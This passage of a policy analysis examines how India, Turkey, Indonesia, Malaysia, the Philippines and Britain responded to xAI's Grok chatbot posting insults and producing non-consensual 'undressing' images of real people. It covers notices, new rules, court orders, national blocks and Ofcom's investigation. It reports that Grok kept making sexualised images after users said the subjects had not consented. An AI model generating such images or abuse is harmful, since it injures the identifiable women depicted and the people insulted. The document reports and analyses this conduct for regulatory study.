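The undressing images led to a much firmer response. On 2 January 2026, after complaints from members of Parliament, MeitY sent X's chief compliance officer a notice requiring X to remove obscene and sexually explicit content immediately, act against the accounts responsible and report within 72 hours on what it had done. The report also had to describe the compliance officer's role in overseeing these steps.

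The notice required X not only to remove content but also to review how Grok processed requests, generated replies, handled images and applied its safety limits. According to The Wire, the ministry also demanded that Grok produce no nudity or sexually explicit material at all. That is stricter than Indian criminal law, under which nudity is not automatically obscene. By threatening X's immunity, the ministry could ask for a standard for Grok's behaviour that Parliament had never enacted.

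MeitY warned that "your platform, its responsible officers and the users" might face legal consequences. It did not list the developer, xAI, although most of the review concerned work that only xAI's engineers could do. By then one group owned both X and xAI, so the ministry could put pressure on xAI through X.

X asked for two more days and answered on 7 January. *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Sinha, 2026) reports that the government found the reply long but lacking in detail. X described its general policies on removing content, including non-consensual sexual images, but did not summarise what it had done about Grok or set out future safeguards. That weekend officials said that X had "accepted its mistake", blocked about 3,500 items and deleted about 600 accounts.

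The figures come from Indian officials and concern what users had posted or requested. Deleting 600 accounts doesn't change what Grok will generate for other users. X did restrict Grok's pictures of real people in the same fortnight, but so many governments were complaining that nobody can say how much of the change was due to India.

X kept its immunity, and no Indian court appears to have ruled on whether Section 79 covers Grok. Sinha thinks that MeitY, which once sent police to deliver notices, was more cautious than in earlier disputes because President Trump's administration opposes foreign regulation of American technology companies. X answered within days and removed content, even though MeitY has threatened platforms with the loss of safe harbour so often that a company could reasonably doubt whether it will ever carry out the threat.

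### The rules of February 2026

Five weeks after the notice, MeitY amended the rules. It notified the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* on 10 February, and they took effect on 20 February. Ajit Kumar, who had signed the letter to X, also signed the amendment. The ministry had published a draft in October 2025, well before the undressing images.

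Some descriptions mix up the draft and the final text. Sinha, writing in January, dates the amendment to November 2025 and describes a label covering at least 10 per cent of a picture. Lexplosion's *Information Technology Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code Rules 2021* (2025) reproduces a draft with that requirement, but the final text in the Gazette, where India publishes its laws, contains no such figure. The November date may come from a separate change, described in Mondaq's *2025 IT Rules Amendment*, that allowed only senior officials to order removals from 15 November 2025.

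The rules cover "synthetically generated information", meaning audio, visual or audio-visual material that someone created or altered with a computer, that appears real, and that shows a person or event in a way people are likely to take for the real thing. A convincing fake photograph of a minister in a bikini would be covered, but a cartoon of a minister normally would not. Routine editing is exempt, and so are educational materials, provided nobody uses the exemption to make false records. ThePrint's *AI-assisted content for educational purpose, clarity exempt from synthetic labelling* (2026) reported that MeitY repeated these exemptions in a set of answers the day after it issued the rules.

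The final definition covers only sound and pictures, not text alone. The draft used the word "information", which could include a written answer. SpicyIP's *Regulating Artificially Generated Media* (2026) calls the new definition significantly expanded, but although the definition is longer, it does not expand its coverage of text.

An intermediary that offers a tool for making synthetic content must now take reasonable technical measures to stop users from making anything illegal with it. Forbidden material includes child abuse imagery, non-consensual intimate images, deceptive depictions of real people, and pictures that are obscene, "vulgar, indecent" or invasive of bodily privacy. Other synthetic content must carry a prominent label, or a spoken notice at the start of a recording, and, where technically feasible, hidden data identifying the tool. Large social networks must also ask users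 whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer.

These duties apply to the tool before anyone publishes the result, so they could reach the standalone Grok as well as its account on X. But they apply only if the company behind the tool is an intermediary, which the rules assume. The rules also clarify that a platform that filters or removes content to comply does not "select or modify" it, and does not lose its immunity by doing so.

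The rules put much of the legal risk on the user. A company must warn its users that "directing, instructing or otherwise causing" its tool to make illegal content may lead to punishment, and that a victim may learn the user's identity where the law allows. The rules never mention developers as such, so a developer that leaves another company to offer the tool has no duty under them, even if the way it trained the model caused the problem.

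### The new deadlines

The best-known change is the deadline for obeying a court order or an official removal notice, which fell from 36 hours to three. The three-hour deadline covers all unlawful content, including posts by people, and starts when the platform receives the order or notice. After a user complains, a platform has two hours instead of 24 to remove nude, sexual or "artificially morphed" images of that user, and 36 hours instead of 72 to remove several other kinds of prohibited content.

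When Grok was making undressing images, X was therefore already required to remove many of them within a day of a victim's complaint. Faster removal would have helped some women, but Grok could produce a new picture in seconds, so the duty to prevent such pictures is the more relevant reform.

Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2026), an Indian law firm, thinks platforms may be unable to meet the new deadlines in practice. The firm also sees a conflict with earlier case law. In 2015 the Supreme Court wanted to avoid making companies judge what is illegal, but a company must do so if it has to find and stop illegal content on its own initiative. A cautious platform will delete whatever an official objects to, because three hours is hardly enough time for a lawyer to read the notice and form a view.

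The rules would have done little about the abuse of March 2025. Grok's insults were text, so xAI would have had no duty to prevent or label them. Officials could have ordered X to remove particular replies within three hours, but only after identifying a law that the replies broke, and vulgarity was probably not enough. The rules would not have covered Gemini's answer about Modi either. The new duties would have applied if Grok had spoken the same insults in a convincing imitation of a politician's voice.

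### X's challenge to the Sahyog portal

X has been fighting in court since March 2025 against Sahyog, a website that Indian officials use to send removal notices to platforms. A cybercrime unit of the Home Ministry runs the site. The case will help determine how easily officials can have a chatbot's posts removed, although it is not about Grok.

According to Bar and Bench's *Karnataka High Court reserves judgment in X Corp's challenge to Sahyog portal*, X argued that officials were using Section 79 to block content while avoiding the safeguards of Section 69A. X says Section 79 only describes when a platform loses its immunity and gives nobody the power to order removals. The government argues that a platform that wants immunity must accept its conditions.

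On 24 September 2025 Justice M. Nagaprasanna of the Karnataka High Court dismissed the petition. The judge held that social media could not remain in "a state of anarchic freedom" (quoted in Verdictum's *No Social Media Platform Can Treat Indian Marketplace As A Mere Playground*). According to *US jurisprudence cannot be transplanted into Indian soil* (Bose, 2025), the ruling also rejected American free-speech doctrine as a guide to Indian law. As an American company, X could not invoke India's constitutional right to free speech, because Article 19 protects only citizens.

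JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) calls this reasoning weak because Article 14's guarantee of equality does protect foreign companies. The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal* criticizes the 351-page judgment for giving only "lip service" to the limits on restricting speech. In a statement quoted by The Wire (2025), X replied that its users' voices were at stake. That argument is weaker for a chatbot, because an Indian whose post is removed can go to court as a speaker, but nobody in India has spoken when Grok replies. Readers might still claim a right to receive information.

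X appealed on 14 November 2025 (Plumber, *X Corp Moves Karnataka High Court In Appeal Against Ruling*, 2025). To show that it was not defying Indian law, it told the court that it had complied with 26,641 of the 29,118 government removal requests it received in the first half of 2025, or 91 per cent (LexisNexis, *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*). On 10 March 2026 the court asked the government to respond to the appeal (South First, *Karnataka HC seeks Union government’s response on X Corp’s petition*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

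If X wins, officials may have to remove a chatbot's posts under Section 69A, which does not allow removal for obscenity alone. If it loses, a sufficiently senior police officer can send a notice through the portal and expect the post to be removed within three hours. Critics already see the power as a political tool. Singh's *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* describes its use in 2026 against posts by journalists, activists and political parties, with little explanation to the people affected. In early December MeitY advised platforms to show users the notices against their posts, but the advice does not cover blocking orders, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026).

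### An answer from the government, and a plan to limit safe harbour

On 29 July 2026 a member of Parliament asked the government whether chatbots are intermediaries, and whether it would distinguish systems that give access to other people's content from those that generate their own. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for information technology, replied that the answer "depends upon the nature of the service provided" and on what the system does, as ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026) reported. He announced no separate guidelines, so more than two years after Gemini's answer about Modi, the government was still leaving the matter to be decided case by case.

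India does not seem to have taken formal action against a chatbot in the later months of 2026, but politicians and officials kept threatening other services with the loss of safe harbour immunity, apparently both for leaving content up and for removing it. In August the government told Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that the immunity does not cover child sexual abuse material, according to Hindustan Times' *No safe harbour in case of child sexual abuse content* (2026). The same month a parliamentary committee warned that Meta could lose its immunity unless its chief executive apologised for the company's brief removal of a video of Modi, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta warned of ‘safe harbour’ protection loss over Modi reel row* (2026).

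In November officials told Business Standard that the government was considering ending blanket immunity for any platform whose algorithms rank, promote or suppress users' posts. Only messaging services that deliver content without interfering would keep it. The talks are at an early stage, and the change would need an act of Parliament. Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech* reports that officials are also considering requiring advance notice of major product changes. Such a rule might have given MeitY a chance to object to X's photo-altering feature before its launch.

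The reasoning behind the plan applies even more strongly to chatbots, because if ranking other people's posts makes a company responsible for them, writing a new post surely does. But the proposal concerns "user-generated content", and unless Parliament adds something about machine-generated replies, it will leave open whether the user, X or xAI is responsible for what Grok writes. The proposal would also weaken MeitY's leverage over X, because a platform without immunity has less reason to obey when the ministry sends a letter threatening to remove it.

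## Blocking a chatbot or its posts: Turkey, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

India threatened to remove X's immunity but never blocked Grok. Turkey blocked particular posts, while Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked the chatbot itself. News reports called all of these measures bans, although they differed in what they blocked and which companies had to carry them out.

### Four measures called a ban

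| Measure | Who carries it out | How users get round it | Lawful use it also stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing or hiding listed posts | The platform | A VPN, if the platform hides the posts in only one country; asking the chatbot again | Little, if the list is accurate |
| Withholding an account | The platform | A VPN; the chatbot's private chat | Everything else the account posts |
| Cutting off a website or app | Internet providers; app stores can stop new downloads | A VPN or a foreign SIM card; the same chatbot inside another service | Every other use, from translation to programming |
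| Disabling one feature | The company that runs the chatbot | Rewording the request; using another tool | Harmless uses of that feature |

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a server in another country. The user then appears to websites to be in that country, and the local internet provider sees only a connection to the server.

Internet providers can't block individual posts on X because X encrypts its traffic. They can see that a subscriber has connected to X, but not which posts she is reading. A court that wants one of Grok's replies removed therefore needs X's cooperation. If X refuses, the authorities can only block or slow down all of X. Turkish law lets them cut a large social network's bandwidth by up to 90 per cent if it ignores removal orders.

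Internet providers can block a separate website such as grok.com. Before connecting, a browser looks up the site's numerical address in a directory, and a provider can make its own directory return a false address or none. This costs providers little, but users can avoid it by switching to a foreign directory. Providers can also refuse connections to the address itself, or check the start of each connection for the site's name and block those that contain it. Users then need a VPN or a foreign SIM card to reach the site.

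None of these measures easily separates Grok's replies from the rest of X. Even Dataconomy's *Türkiye blocks Grok nationwide over alleged insults* (2025) expressed doubt that Turkey could block the chatbot without blocking X.

Apple and Google can withdraw an app from their stores in one country, but copies already on people's phones keep working. *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that three US senators asked both companies on 9 January 2026 to enforce their terms of service against X and Grok. None of the four governments seems to have relied on the app stores.

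The narrowest response to the undressing images would have been to switch off the tool that altered photographs of real people. Only xAI and X could do that, so the three Southeast Asian governments blocked what they could and demanded that the companies do the rest.

### Turkey's order of July 2025

Ankara's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace, a single-judge court, issued the order of 9 July 2025, which covered some 50 of Grok's posts. X deleted some of them and hid the others from users in Turkey, according to the Turkish news site bianet. The transport minister, Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, said that Turkey had not yet imposed a total ban but would do so if necessary, according to Reuters. bianet also mentions an order from the same period against Grok as a whole, which nobody carried out. That is hard to reconcile with the minister's remark, but on either account Grok itself remained available in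 Turkey.

The legal basis was Law 5651, Turkey's internet law of 2007. Article 8 lists offences that justify blocking, including obscenity, illegal gambling and the sexual abuse of children, but not insulting the president. Article 8/A is much broader and allows blocking to protect national security or public order, the two grounds the judge gave. Another article had protected people against posts that violated their personal rights, but the Constitutional Court struck it down with effect from October 2024. These gaps may help explain why the judge treated a chatbot's swearing as a threat to national security.

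According to xAI, the faulty code behind the July 2025 posts stopped running at about 1 a.m. Turkish time on 9 July. The court's order came later that day, so it removed old posts and probably did not affect what Grok wrote next.

The Ankara chief prosecutor also opened a criminal investigation. Gönenç Gürkaynak, a lawyer who represents X in Turkey, said he could not have predicted that Grok would "face direct criminal prosecution", according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey bans content of X’s AI chatbot Grok amid criminal probe*. Grok itself cannot be prosecuted, because Turkish criminal law punishes only human beings. The possible suspects are users who provoked the insults and people at the companies. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone.

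### The order against Grok's account

In September 2025 a court ordered X to withhold the whole @grok account, again under Article 8/A. EngelliWeb, a project of Turkey's Freedom of Expression Association (İFÖD) that tracks blocked content, made the order public. When *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* (Nazli, 2025) reported it on 11 September, the court had not been identified and X had not applied the order. It had still not been enforced by August 2026, as the Stockholm Center for Freedom reported in *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* (2026).

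If X had obeyed and withheld the account, people in Turkey could not have seen Grok's public replies or called on it under other users' posts. As bianet pointed out, they could still have used Grok through the private chat built into X.

X has complied more readily with orders against accounts that belong to people. In August 2026 it withheld the account of the presidential candidacy office of Ekrem İmamoğlu, the jailed mayor of Istanbul, which had around 225,700 followers. X said that Turkish law required this and challenged the order in court, according to Reuters' *X says Turkish court ordered block of Istanbul Mayor Imamoglu’s candidacy account* (2026). It has not publicly explained why it treated its own chatbot differently. The authorities may never have pressed the order against Grok. They could have slowed down X to enforce it, but apparently did not care enough to do so.

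### From insults to allegations of corruption

Turkish courts have continued to block individual replies. Expression Interrupted, a project that monitors press freedom, found at least 12 blocked posts in four cases, which the Stockholm Center for Freedom describes. The table lists these cases with the two 2025 orders against the insults and the account.

| Date of order | What it covered | What happened |
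|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (doubtful) | 4 posts alleging that a deputy minister's relative got a civil service job without the required exam | Access blocked |
| 9 July 2025 | About 50 posts, for insults | X deleted some and hid the rest in Turkey |
| September 2025 | The whole @grok account | Not enforced by August 2026 |
| December 2025 | 3 posts about alleged stock market manipulation involving another deputy minister | Access blocked |
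| March 2026 | 3 posts about an academic appointment at Recep Tayyip Erdoğan University | Access blocked |
| August 2026 | 2 posts about alleged fake diplomas at a university linked to a politician's wife | Access blocked |

The date of the February order is doubtful because every report at the time described the July order as the first of its kind in the world. Either it dates from another year, or those reports were wrong.

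The July 2025 order dealt with vulgar abuse that Grok had written. The 12 other posts concerned alleged favouritism and fraud among officials and people close to them. At least one order, issued in December 2025, covered Grok's answers as well as 177 news reports and social media posts, including some by an opposition member of parliament, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Grok-generated posts along with 177 news reports blocked by Turkish court*.

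An official libelled by a chatbot's invented accusation deserves a remedy, but Article 8/A lets a judge block a post for endangering security or order without deciding whether its allegations are false. The lawyer Faruk Çayır warned that if the authorities went further and tried to stop AI systems from answering questions on particular subjects, this could amount to preventive censorship. The orders known so far have not done that. A user whose answer has been blocked can ask Grok again, and a court would have to issue a new order for each reply.

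These few posts are a small part of what Turkey blocks. The country had blocked 1.26 million web addresses by the end of 2024, according to figures Nazli reports. Court rulings accounted for only 938 of the roughly 310,000 added that year, while the national football federation accounted for more than 50,000.

Political blocking on X increased sharply in the autumn of 2026. According to bianet's *Turkey blocked access to nearly 5,000 X accounts in three months* (2026), İFÖD counted orders against at least 4,947 accounts between September and November, more than half of them in November. Some of these orders concerned gambling or obscenity, but İFÖD considers mass orders against political content a major factor. In October, 21 human rights groups urged platforms to resist the orders, according to Associated Press' *Rights groups urge social media platforms to resist Turkish orders* (2026).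 The same month, the authorities targeted the X accounts of EngelliWeb, as bianet's *Turkey bans online censorship monitor’s X account* (2026) describes, and of bianet itself. Both had publicized the order against Grok's account.

Turkey has done all this without a law on AI. A bill from November 2025 would treat the user as the offender when they get an AI system to produce an insult, but Parliament does not appear to have passed it.

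### Indonesia, 10 January to 1 February 2026

Indonesia was the first country to block Grok itself. Its communications ministry, Komdigi, had looked into the undressing images and found that Grok lacked adequate measures to stop users from making pornography out of people's photographs, according to VOI's *Komdigi Speaks Out on the Abuse of AI Grok in X*. On 10 January 2026 the minister, Meutya Hafid, announced a temporary block to protect women, children and the wider public. She described sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images) made without consent as a serious violation of human rights.

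The ministry relied on a 2020 regulation for private operators of electronic systems. Under Article 9, an operator must ensure that its system does not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited information. Because the article covers facilitating, the ministry did not have to decide whether Grok or its user had made a picture. The power is also very broad, since prohibited information includes material that causes public unrest.

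*Pemblokiran Sementara Grok dan Alarm ”Deepfake” di Indonesia* (Ashri, 2026), published in the newspaper Kompas, reports that Hafid gave no end date for the block and did not say which of Grok's services it covered. At 7 a.m. on 12 January, two days into the block, Kompas could still use Grok on Grok's website and on X. Ashri mentions two suspected reasons, that the block was only days old and that people were using VPNs. On X, only paying subscribers could freely make or edit pictures, a restriction X had imposed itself.

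Meanwhile, the chatbot went on answering questions, but many X users complained that they couldn't send direct messages, and some had trouble posting comments. Nobody established that the block had caused these problems.

X then wrote to the minister. According to Antara News' *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*, the company described stronger technical safeguards, limits on certain features, tighter internal rules and procedures for responding to incidents. On 1 February the ministry began to restore access. Alexander Sabar, the senior official in charge, said that it would keep checking these measures and could block Grok again if X broke its promises. (An industry newsletter, ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026), had announced Grok's return to Indonesia a week too early.)

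### Malaysia, from 11 January 2026

Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, wrote to X Corp. and xAI on 3 and 8 January, demanding effective safeguards against images that might break Malaysian law. It cited Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which bans sending obscene, indecent or grossly offensive content over a network. X replied on 7 and 9 January.

According to The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026), the MCMC found these replies insufficient because they relied mainly on users to report bad images and did not address the risks in "the design and operation of the AI tool". Of the three governments, Malaysia's explained most clearly in public what it had asked for and why the answer was inadequate.

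The MCMC restricted access to Grok on 11 January. An AFP reporter in Kuala Lumpur sent the chatbot several requests that day and got no response, according to a report carried by LexisNexis. This suggests that the block was more effective than Indonesia's, although only one person's test supports it. Two days later the authorities announced legal action against X and xAI, but this does not appear to have led to a court ruling.

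Access returned by the weekend of 24 and 25 January. X had promised "additional preventive and security measures", according to a later AFP report carried by LexisNexis. That promise is too general for outsiders to tell whether X has kept it. The MCMC said it would watch the company closely.

### The Philippines, 16 to 21 January 2026

On 14 January, X announced that it would limit Grok's pictures of real people. Hours later, Philippine officials said they expected telecommunications companies to block Grok "by tonight", according to AFP's *Philippines plans to ban Grok 'by tonight' over deepfakes*. The country's technology department, the DICT, sent the telecommunications regulator a formal request on 16 January and gave it 24 hours to comply.

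By that afternoon internet providers had cut off Grok's website and separate app, but Grok still worked on X, as BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk’s Grok AI* reported. Blocking only the website and app made some sense, because X's new limits on undressing people did not apply to them. Filipinos lost the less restricted version of Grok, including its harmless uses, but could still use the version on X, which had made the scandal public.

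The department invoked the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT orders blocking of Grok AI over public safety risks* (2026). The act was a weak legal basis because the Supreme Court had struck down, in 2014, the clause that let the Justice Department block online material without a court order. The block ended after five days, so courts had little time to consider whether another provision allowed it.

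On 19 January the department accepted xAI's corrections but did not specify them, as Technobaboy's *DICT acknowledges xAI’s fixes, Grok set for comeback in Philippines* (2026) noted. It lifted the block on 21 January after a technical assessment by several agencies. Public accounts of the corrections differ:

- The government's cybercrime centre said Grok would "no longer use any content manipulation", according to Reuters' *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026). Taken literally, that would rule out even removing a stranger from the background of a holiday photo.
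- Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026) describes a pledge to disable manipulation features that people could use for deepfakes, and to exclude all pornography.
- GizGuide's *DICT lifts ban* (2026) mentions stricter limits on requests about real people, which suggests that some such requests would remain possible.

xAI had said that it would make these changes specifically for the Philippine market, according to NTD's *Philippines to End Ban on X’s AI Chatbot Grok* (2026). A promise limited to one country protects its people only from other users there. Someone in Canada could still undress a Filipina.

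### Does blocking work as a bargaining tool?

A fine is usually a single payment, and a lawsuit can take years. During a block, the company loses users every day, but the block can end as soon as the company cooperates, so both sides have a reason to settle quickly. The government can also easily reimpose the block. *Grok* (Trajano, 2026), a commentary for Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, describes all three Southeast Asian blocks as "conditional and corrective". The governments could act without waiting for a law on AI because they already had powers and procedures for blocking pornography and gambling sites.

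Malaysia provides the best evidence that a block can change a company's position. X's answer to the Malaysian regulator was about user reports before the block, but after it X promised the same regulator further measures on the same problem. However, X announced its restrictions between those two answers, under pressure from many governments at once, so it might have made the same promise without a block. The Philippines imposed its block after X's announcement, so that block can have achieved at most the additional promises about the app and website.

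The pressure a block creates depends on how much the company wants the market. Indonesia was X's third-largest country in early 2025, with 25.2 million accounts. Reddit, an American discussion site, put up with an Indonesian block for 11 years. The government lifted it in July 2026 after Reddit complied with the country's rules, according to Antara News' *Indonesia lifts 11-year Reddit ban after regulatory compliance* (2026). Blocking may work eventually, but a remedy that takes 11 years would do little to help a woman whose altered photograph is already online.

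The bargain also needs terms that somebody can check. Indonesian and Philippine officials said they would monitor Grok, and Indonesia promised to test X's measures continuously. Those promises would be easier to judge if either government had published which requests it tried, in which languages, and how often Grok refused.

### Evasion, and the cost to everyone else

People can get around a block with a VPN, and Nazli reports that VPNs are widely used in Turkey. The Turkish regulator has tried to close off such routes. Global Voices reports that in July 2025, a day after the order against Grok's posts, it blocked many foreign sellers of eSIMs, the digital SIM cards that let a phone connect through a foreign operator. Most casual users probably won't go to this trouble to see a chatbot's reply, but a man who wants a chatbot to undress a colleague in a photo has a stronger motive and needs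 to get past the block only once.

A user can also switch to another app. Septiaji Eko Nugroho, who leads the Indonesian anti-hoax group Mafindo, supported the block but told Kompas that the government should extend it to other "nudification" apps, of which researchers had identified 19. Trajano warns that blocking one tool in one country may push users towards services with even fewer rules. Unlike Grok, though, few of those apps post their results in public.

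Blocking a whole chatbot also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Students, programmers and translators in three countries lost access to Grok because other people had abused its image editor. A block is easier to justify if it is short and if the company has already ignored a narrower request. Malaysia made two such requests before it blocked Grok. The Philippines blocked it the day after announcing the plan, although X was already changing the product.

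### Insults to a president and sexual images

Blocking works better against insults than against sexual images. A government that wants to stop its citizens from reading a rude remark about the president can mostly do so by blocking the remark within its borders. But an altered sexual photograph harms a woman in Jakarta even if a user in another country generated it, and her employer or relatives abroad can still see it. Only changing Grok everywhere would protect her, so the case for blocking it over sexual images depends mostly on whether the block persuades the company to make that change.

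The case for intervening is much stronger for the images than for the insults. The images hurt identifiable people who have usually done nothing to invite attention, and the public loses very little when a chatbot refuses to make them. *Censorship, public safety and the limits of free speech* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, contrasts action against Grok's sexual deepfakes with Iran's internet blackout after protests, which it regards as real censorship. A president has plenty of ways to reply to an insult, and citizens need to be able to criticise him. The chatbot's coarsest abuse added little to Turkish political debate, but Turkey then used the same Article 8/A to block Grok's answers about exam-free appointments and fake diplomas.

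The Southeast Asian governments also told the companies, at least in outline, what would end the blocks. The Turkish orders against posts set no such condition, and xAI could not have got the posts back by improving Grok.

A judge approved Turkey's block, whereas ministries and regulators imposed the other three. A judge's approval is an important safeguard in principle, but it offers little protection if the law lets almost any embarrassing allegation count as a threat to public order.

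Governments can also use the powers they use against sexual images to restrict political speech. Malaysian prosecutors charged the graphic artist Fahmi Reza under Section 233 in 2022 over satire of politicians. *Monitoring figures on social media takedowns in Indonesia* (2026) reports that the digital rights group SAFEnet and the media monitor Remotivi had recorded 127 restricted or removed social media items by 8 November 2026 and attributed 94 to requests from Komdigi. Nafian (2026) reported in *Disebut Batasi Konten Karhutla, Komdigi Siap Buka Data* that the ministry was accused of restricting posts about forest fires and offered to compare its records with the groups' list.

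Indonesian platforms now have four hours to carry out the ministry's orders to cut off access to content, although the content's owner can object, according to *Aturan Takedown Konten 4 Jam Lewat Kepmen, Komdigi Buka Suara* (Hutasoit, 2026). The ministry says it is also preparing a system of public notices before it cuts off access, but by mid-November it had not set a start date.

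## Which chatbots the law covers: Britain and Australia

Indonesia blocked Grok under a regulation that covers almost any electronic system. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, impose much heavier penalties, but it applies only to certain kinds of online service, and chatbots as such are not among them. Ofcom could therefore investigate the undressing images that Grok posted on X, but it could not investigate identical images that Grok made for someone using the Grok app.

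The gap exists mostly because the act was planned before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The plans go back to a white paper that the government produced when Jeremy Wright was the minister responsible, in 2018 and 2019, as Wright recalled in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026). The officials who designed the law were thinking of social networks, so its main duties concern what users show each other. If a man posts a fake nude picture of a colleague on a social network, the network has duties towards everyone who might see it, but if a chatbot makes him the same picture and he keeps it on his phone, no other user has seen it.

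### Three ways to fall under the act

Two weeks before the undressing images peaked, Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explained which services the act covers:

- A user-to-user service lets people share messages, pictures or other content with each other.
- A search service lets people search more than one website or database.
- A pornography provider publishes pornographic images, video or audio, and must check that its users are adults.

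A chatbot is regulated only if it fits one of these descriptions. Even then the regulation is partial, because each category imposes different duties for a different kind of content.

| Chatbot | How it falls under the act | What the act leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Grok replying on X | As part of a user-to-user service | Replies that offend adults but break no law |
| Standalone Grok drawing an image | As a pornography provider, if it can draw pornography | The making of an illegal image that only the requester sees |
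| A chatbot that searches the web | As a search service | What it writes or draws without searching |
| A companion chatbot, which plays a friend or partner | Often not at all | Private text, including encouragement to self-harm |

X could argue that even Grok's replies on its platform fall outside the act. The act counts a bot as a user only if the company providing the service does not control it, and X could say that Grok belongs to its own corporate group, so its replies are not user content. However, the act also treats anything made with an automated tool as the content of the user who applied the tool, and someone who tags Grok and writes "put her in a bikini" is arguably doing that. This reading would bring Grok's replies under the British act, although in India it would help X claim immunity.

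The act also provides that content can amount to an offence even if a bot generated it, so Ofcom doesn't have to find a human author first. Most speech laws leave this question open.

Standalone Grok can search the web, and may count as a search service when it answers a question about the news. That doesn't protect a woman whose photograph a user uploads for alteration, because altering it involves no search. Ofcom (2026) added in a February statement that the law also covers a chatbot's images if users can share them with other users of the chatbot. Grok has "share" functions, as AI Forensics noted, but the law would then presumably cover only the sharing of an image, not its creation.

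The act covers only some companion chatbots. Some let users publish characters for others to talk to, which makes them user-to-user services. Others can produce sexual pictures and must check users' ages. Ofcom has opened an investigation under the age-check requirement into Novi, a companion chatbot service, according to GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety*. But a companion chatbot that only exchanges text with one person falls outside the act, even if it talks about sex or suicide with a child, because the pornography rules don't cover text.

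### Ofcom's investigation of X

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting people in Britain. X and xAI both replied in time. On 12 January, Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X's Dublin company, X Internet Unlimited Company.

The investigation was about X's precautions. Ofcom does not order platforms to delete particular posts, and it described itself in the announcement as "not a censor". It set out to establish whether X had:

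- assessed the risk that people in Britain would see illegal content, and updated that assessment before making any significant change to the service
- taken appropriate steps to keep "priority" illegal content, including non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, away from people in Britain
- removed illegal content quickly once it knew of it
- taken account of users' protection under privacy law
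- assessed the risks to children and used effective age checks to keep them from pornography.

The duty to update the risk assessment may be the easiest to test, because the question is whether X had assessed its photo-altering feature before introducing it on 29 December. The duty to prevent illegal content is vaguer, because the act requires only "proportionate" measures, and X can argue about what was proportionate.

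X announced its restrictions on Grok's account two days after the investigation began. Ofcom welcomed them but kept the case open, because changes made later don't determine whether X broke the law in December.

On 3 February, Ofcom explained why it was not investigating xAI. The act gave it no power to investigate the creation of illegal images by standalone Grok. It was still considering whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography, and it was still demanding answers from the company. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert summarises this as a finding that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction, which goes too far. Ofcom could still have pursued xAI for letting a child see a pornographic image, but not for making that image of a woman who had never agreed to it. (Britain's privacy regulator, the ICO, does not face this limit in the investigation it opened the same day.)

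In February and March, Ofcom tested X and its built-in version of Grok in what Digital Policy Alert calls a "behavioural audit". According to Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (first published in 2023 and since updated), its researchers used accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled and recorded how X's functions behaved. Unlike X's own answers, this kind of test could show whether X's restrictions worked. Ofcom does not appear to have published the results. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) mentions findings that Grok still made sexualised images after users said the people in them had not consented, but these seem to come from tests by Reuters journalists, not from the audit.

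Ofcom narrowed the case on 14 October. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that some pornography on X had remained accessible to users who had not proved they were adults, but only in specific conditions. The problem had little to do with Grok. X fixed it immediately, and Ofcom dropped the children's duties from the case without making any finding on them. It kept the duties on illegal content, which matter most for the undressing images, and the related duties on reports and complaints.

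The News International made Ofcom's decision sound closer than it was by describing this as a new phase in which the regulator would decide whether X had met its duties. Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had not concluded that there were reasonable grounds to think X had broken the law. If it reaches that conclusion, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before making a final decision. Ofcom promised another update before the end of 2026, but in early December the case was still open and it had not issued a provisional notice.

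In May, X made separate promises to Ofcom about illegal hate and terrorist content. It agreed to provide quarterly performance data for a year and to withhold, in Britain, accounts run by or for banned terrorist organisations. Ofcom reported on these promises the same day it narrowed the Grok case. It said X was reviewing reported posts faster, but that Ofcom still had concerns. None of this resolves the case about images. That case also does not cover the July 2025 posts, although the duties on illegal content had taken effect that March and some of Grok's antisemitic replies might have been illegal in Britain.

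### Fines, and the high bar for blocking

If Ofcom finds that X broke the law, it can order the company to take specific steps and fine it up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. When Ofcom opened the case, it had investigated more than 90 platforms but issued only six fines, including its first £1 million fine, against the pornography company AVS Group.

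Ofcom issued one of the six fines to an AI "nudification" site, which turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes, because it lacked robust age checks. An adult who passed such a check could still have used the site to make fake nudes of anyone.

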